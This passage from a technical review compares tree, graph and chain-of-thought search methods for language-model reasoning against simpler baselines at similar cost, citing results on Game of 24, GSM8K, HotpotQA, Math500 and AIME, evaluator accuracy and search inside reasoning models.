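On the Game of 24, the graph barely beat direct answering, which solved 10% of puzzles. Merging can't help much there because most pairs of first equations share a number, and each number can be used only once. A solution to 4, 9, 10 and 13 can't include both 13 - 9 and 13 - 10, for example. But the graph was Ding and colleagues' adaptation and used far fewer calls than the trees, so the results don't show how it would do with the same number. On the Pocket Cube, the graph nearly matched the larger tree with about a sixth of the calls.

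Document merging suits a graph much better, and the graph and tree scored similarly on it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite scores of 6.52 for a chain, 7.56 for a graph and 7.72 for a tree. The chain used about 3,200 tokens, the graph 27,700 and the tree 51,500. The graph achieved most of the tree's gain over the chain with about half the tree's tokens, but it used almost nine times as many as the chain.

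*Reasoning Topology Matters* (Huang, 2026) tested a different graph method, in which a model builds a network of facts, subgoals and conclusions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several sources, the graph method scored 91% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 88% for a tree. According to the abstract, a language model judged both sets of answers by their meaning, but the methods section describes the tree's results as based on matching text. Switching between these scoring methods changed the graph's score by 14 to 18 points, so the three-point lead means little unless both were scored the same way.

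In *GraphEvoResearcher*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether a graph contributes anything beyond extra computation. They had a DeepSeek model write claims and label which ones supported or contradicted each other. With about two calls per question, the method solved 98% of 50 GSM8K questions and 92% of 50 MATH questions. Self-consistency with two chains solved 98% and 90%, a difference of one question. Liu and colleagues then replayed the model's stored replies with the graph-based rules for stopping and repairing switched on or off, and no question changed between right and wrong. The gain over a single answer came from having the model take a second pass. Their program had never used the links between claims to choose an answer, and adding a step that did so corrected one more answer.

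## 2024 to 2026: tests against simpler methods at similar cost

The 2023 papers seldom tested simpler methods with as much computation as the tree and graph methods used. From 2024, several groups measured or capped the computation each method used. Most of their tests used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or small open models, all much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

### The Game of 24 with the cost counted

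In 2024, Wang, Jain and colleagues reran Tree of Thoughts on the same 100 puzzles. They counted how often the highest-ranked final answer was right and how often at least one final answer was right. For chain-of-thought, the highest-ranked answer was chosen by vote.

| Method | Generator | Evaluator | Top answer right | Any answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, b = 5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% |
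| Tree, b = 3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 77% | 77% |
| Tree, b = 1 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 65% | 65% |
| Tree, b = 5 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 68% | 72% |
| Tree | GPT-4 | Random choice | 0% | 4% |
| 100 chains | GPT-4 | None | 17% | 56% |
| Tree, b = 5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 25% | 35% |
| 100 chains | GPT-3.5 | None | 4% | 46% |

The tree's two scores are close together, so it probably matters little which of them Yao and colleagues reported as 74%.

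With GPT-4 as the generator, the tree beat both voting and best of 100. At August 2023 prices, running the tree on the 100 puzzles cost $159.87 with GPT-4 as the evaluator and $33.53 with GPT-3.5. If the generator cost the same in both runs, GPT-4's judgements of states made up at least 79% of the larger bill. With the GPT-3.5 evaluator, the tree cost about $0.34 per puzzle and solved more puzzles than best of 100, for which Yao and colleagues reported a cost of $0.47 per puzzle. This is good evidence that a tree can be worth its cost, although few tasks have partial solutions as easy to judge as two or three numbers.

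The extra calls alone did not produce the gain. When a random evaluator chose which states to keep, even the best of the program's final answers was right on only 4% of puzzles.

With GPT-3.5, the ranking depends on whether the user has an exact checker for answers. The tree beat voting by 25% to 4%, but 100 separate chains more often included a right answer that a checker could pick out (46% of puzzles, compared with 35% for the tree).

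### Repeated sampling with an exact checker

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) asked GPT-4 for up to 150 direct answers to each puzzle and used an exact checker to look for a correct one. This solved 70% of the puzzles, close to the 74% solved by the original Tree of Thoughts. They chose 150 because the tree search's reported cost would buy about that many chains of thought. Direct answers are shorter than chains of thought, so the 150 answers probably cost less than the tree search.

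When code can check the answer, asking the same question repeatedly works almost as well as searching. But Tree of Thoughts got its score using only GPT-4's own judgement of partial solutions, so it might also work on tasks that have no exact checker, though only if the model judges partial solutions well on those tasks too.

A four-point difference between two papers means little, because results for the same method have differed by more. GPT-4 solved 42% of the puzzles with 25 direct answers per puzzle in Stechly and colleagues' test, but 33% of the same puzzles with 100 in Yao and colleagues' test. The gap must come from details such as the prompt, the settings or the model version.

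Stechly and colleagues also replaced the exact checker with GPT-4. The model proposed an answer, checked it, and tried again with its own criticism in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. This method solved 3% of the puzzles, compared with 5% when GPT-4 gave a single answer. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 21% of correct expressions and accepted 10% of incorrect ones. When only 5% of answers are correct, a checker with those error rates accepts more than twice as many incorrect answers as correct ones.

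When GPT-4 reasoned step by step before each verdict, it rejected only 4% of correct expressions and accepted 0.2% of incorrect ones. The system then solved 32% of the puzzles, but each verdict took 17 times as many output tokens.

In *Thought of Search*, Katz and colleagues (2024) used the model only to write code for the search. For each kind of task, it wrote a function that lists the possible next states and a test that recognises a solution, and an ordinary search program then ran this code. The method solved every problem in four test sets, including the Game of 24, with only a few calls to the model. It suits tasks whose rules can be written as code, which excludes tasks such as writing an essay.

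### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how much a search depends on its evaluator. They had a small model, CodeLlama-13B, write database queries and solve GSM8K math problems by writing Python programs. In the simpler method, re-ranking, the model wrote five complete programs and the system returned the highest-scoring one. The tree search built programs one clause or line at a time. It scored a partial program by having the model complete it and the evaluator judge the completed versions. This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which uses trial completions to decide which branch to extend.

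The researchers controlled the evaluator's accuracy by building an artificial one that had access to the correct answers and reversed its score at a chosen rate. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the evaluator was right 80% of the time or less, and did better only when accuracy reached about 90%.

A search needs a more accurate evaluator than re-ranking does because it acts on more judgements. Re-ranking makes one choice, between finished programs. If a search makes ten choices in a row, and each is right 90% of the time, all ten are right only 35% of the time.

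They then used language models as evaluators and let them see what each program produced when it ran. The table gives the share of correct answers with the strongest of these on each test set, and with a perfect evaluator:

| Test set | Re-ranking | Tree search | Re-ranking, perfect evaluator | Tree search, perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (database queries) | 70.3% | 67.5% | 71.0% | 76.2% |
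| Bird (harder queries) | 23.7% | 21.7% | 27.0% | 29.3% |
| GSM8K | 47.6% | 51.0% | 64.1% | 73.0% |

Only the five-point gain on Spider with a perfect evaluator was statistically significant. Tree search was slow, so its GSM8K scores come from only 100 of the 500 questions. On Bird, it took 266 seconds per question, compared with 16 for re-ranking. Re-ranking could have evaluated many more than five programs in that time, so a comparison at equal running time would have been less favorable to tree search.

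Given one right and one wrong GSM8K program, GPT-4 Turbo scored the right one higher 94% of the time, already above the 90% threshold. But Chen, White and colleagues found it too expensive to use in the full search, so they never tested whether tree search would have beaten the simpler methods with it. On the database queries, GPT-4 Turbo scored the right program higher only 76% of the time without seeing the programs' output.

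GPT-4 also accepted too many of its own incorrect answers to do much pruning. Wang, Jain and colleagues found that on MATH problems it accepted 91% of its correct answers, but also more than half of its incorrect ones. On HotpotQA, it accepted 97% of the incorrect answers.

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the later work and similarly finds that search helps most when a program can reliably check the final answer, as in mathematics and code. Search helps little when the evaluator is unreliable, the problem is easy, or judging uses most of the budget. The survey cites gains of 10% to 40% in favourable areas, but these are relative to a single greedy answer, which takes far less computation than a search.

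They also suggest a common way to report computation:

cost ≈ 2 × P₁ × T₁ + 2 × P₂ × T₂ + C

Here P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of parameters in the generator and the evaluator, T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tokens each one processes, and C is the computation used by any other checks. If a generator with 8 billion parameters processes 10,000 tokens and an evaluator with 70 billion processes 2,000, the evaluator uses 1.75 times as much computation as the generator. A comparison that counts only the generator's tokens would therefore leave out most of the computation.

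In creative writing, which has no exact checker, the branches may be too alike. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) had several methods write eight responses to each prompt and counted how many were meaningfully different. At the highest temperature tested, a tree with one level of branching averaged 2.8 different responses and a chain of thought averaged 3.0. The tree's responses were also rated lower for quality.

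The paper's own method gave each branch a different personality and target audience to write for. It averaged 4.9 different responses, compared with 3.8 for a chain of thought with the same options in its prompt, and its responses were of higher quality. The methods produced the same total number of responses but may not have cost the same.

### Newer tree searches on a fixed budget

Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, tested how two newer tree methods use a limited number of tokens. They ran both methods with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and Math500, a set of 500 harder problems, and allowed 3,000 to 10,000 output tokens per problem.

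DPTS, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, often ran out of tokens before it finished a single solution. With the larger model, it produced no answer on 74% of the Math500 problems when given 3,000 tokens, and on 31% when given 10,000. With the smaller model, the same increase in tokens raised its accuracy from 23.4% to 45.5%.

SSDP, by contrast, ran out of branches to explore, so it used about 2,000 tokens per problem whatever its budget. It compares the meaning of neighbouring branches numerically, merges those that seem similar, and permanently drops the unexplored continuations of one of them. With the smaller model and a budget of 3,000 tokens, it ran out of branches on 1,308 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, and accuracy was only 24%. Mahila and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents different ideas too similarly, so that the fixed merging threshold discards distinct approaches.

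The study did not test a single chain or a vote, so it shows how each search fails but not whether either is better than no search.

A search can also save tokens by doing without a separate evaluator. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, used the probabilities that the model assigned to its own thoughts. Their method, Levin tree search, always extends the state with the lowest value of

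g / π

where g is the number of thoughts so far and π is the product of their probabilities. A state two thoughts deep, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, gets 2 / 0.2 = 10. A state one thought deep with a probability of 0.25 gets 1 / 0.25 = 4, so the search extends it first. Depth-first search might spend its whole budget below the first state.

The formula also limits how many states the search extends before it reaches a finished answer. The maximum is the lowest g / π of any finished answer in the sampled tree. But this limit applies to reaching any finished answer, and the first one may be wrong.

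Pendurkar and Sharon capped the number of thoughts, and counted a thought twice if it needed a separate call to evaluate it. Across 28 combinations of model and task, the method did better than depth-first search on 21 and equally well on the other seven. The largest gain was on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, where it raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 49.0% to 70.4%. The same model's accuracy on four-move block-stacking problems rose from 19.0% to 28.6%.

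On these tasks the two methods differed in search order and in how they scored states. Sorting five numbers was the only task on which both relied solely on the model's probabilities, and the gains there were between zero and five points on 100 lists. Much of the advantage on the other tasks may therefore come from dropping the evaluator's calls. The only other baseline was beam search, which was run on fewer tasks, so the study also does not show how the trees compare with voting or repeated sampling.

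### Search inside one long chain

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 can try several approaches within a single reply. According to *Stop Overthinking* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 learned to do this from examples and from reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards for its results on math and coding tasks.

When one attempt fails, such a model can return to an earlier point and try a different approach, much as depth-first search does. In the examples in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), o1 changed direction more abruptly, while DeepSeek-R1 checked its work more often. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking once made a mistake in a check and started again from the beginning.

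Researchers can map these chains as trees after a model has written them. In the trees from *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 tends to cut short its detailed exploration of a line of thought and return to its first steps. Other models, such as Grok 3 mini, switch between lines of thought less often.

The external program in Tree of Thoughts can remove a failed attempt from the prompt and develop several branches at the same time. In a single chain, the model controls when it checks its work, goes back or stops, and it may do so at the wrong time. Failed attempts stay in the text, where they may mislead the model or help it avoid repeating a mistake. However, a single chain avoids repeating the instructions.

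The two approaches can also be combined. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes Stream of Search, which trains a model on the results of searches run by an external program so that the model learns to search without the program.

DeepSeek also tried tree search in training, and listed it among its unsuccessful attempts in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). Its researchers split answers into smaller parts and explored them with Monte Carlo tree search. They found that text branches into far more possibilities than a game such as chess, and that limiting the branches could trap the search among poor solutions. They also found it hard to train an evaluator to judge individual steps. They concluded that the search could improve answers with a good evaluator, but that using it to improve the model repeatedly remained difficult.

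Search inside a chain can waste computation as well. *Stop Overthinking* reports that DeepSeek-R1 took 42 seconds to compare 0.9 and 0.11. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), accuracy on each math problem is highest within a certain range of chain lengths and drops substantially for longer chains.

No published study seems to have run a tree or graph search around a reasoning model and compared it with one long chain, or with a vote, at equal cost. The nearest test is by Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*. They gave three small reasoning models 24,000 tokens of reasoning per problem and divided the tokens up in different ways. The problems were the 30 from a 2024 American mathematics competition, AIME:

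| Use of the 24,000 tokens | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 66.7% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Vote of three chains | 63.3% | 66.7% | 36.7% |
| Answer, criticism and revision | 60.0% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| Three chains, merged by the model | 80.0% | 70.0% | 40.0% |

The merging step resembles aggregation in Graph of Thoughts. Merging gave the best result with Qwen3-8B, but it solved only four more problems than one chain. On the 2025 competition, merging again beat one chain with Qwen3-8B, 73.3% to 60.0%, and matched it with the other two models.

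The single chain may also have been at a disadvantage. When a model was about to stop before using its full token budget, Iacobacci and colleagues inserted the word "Wait" to make it continue. With one chain, Qwen3-8B solved 73.3% of the 2024 problems at 20,000 tokens but only 66.7% at 24,000.
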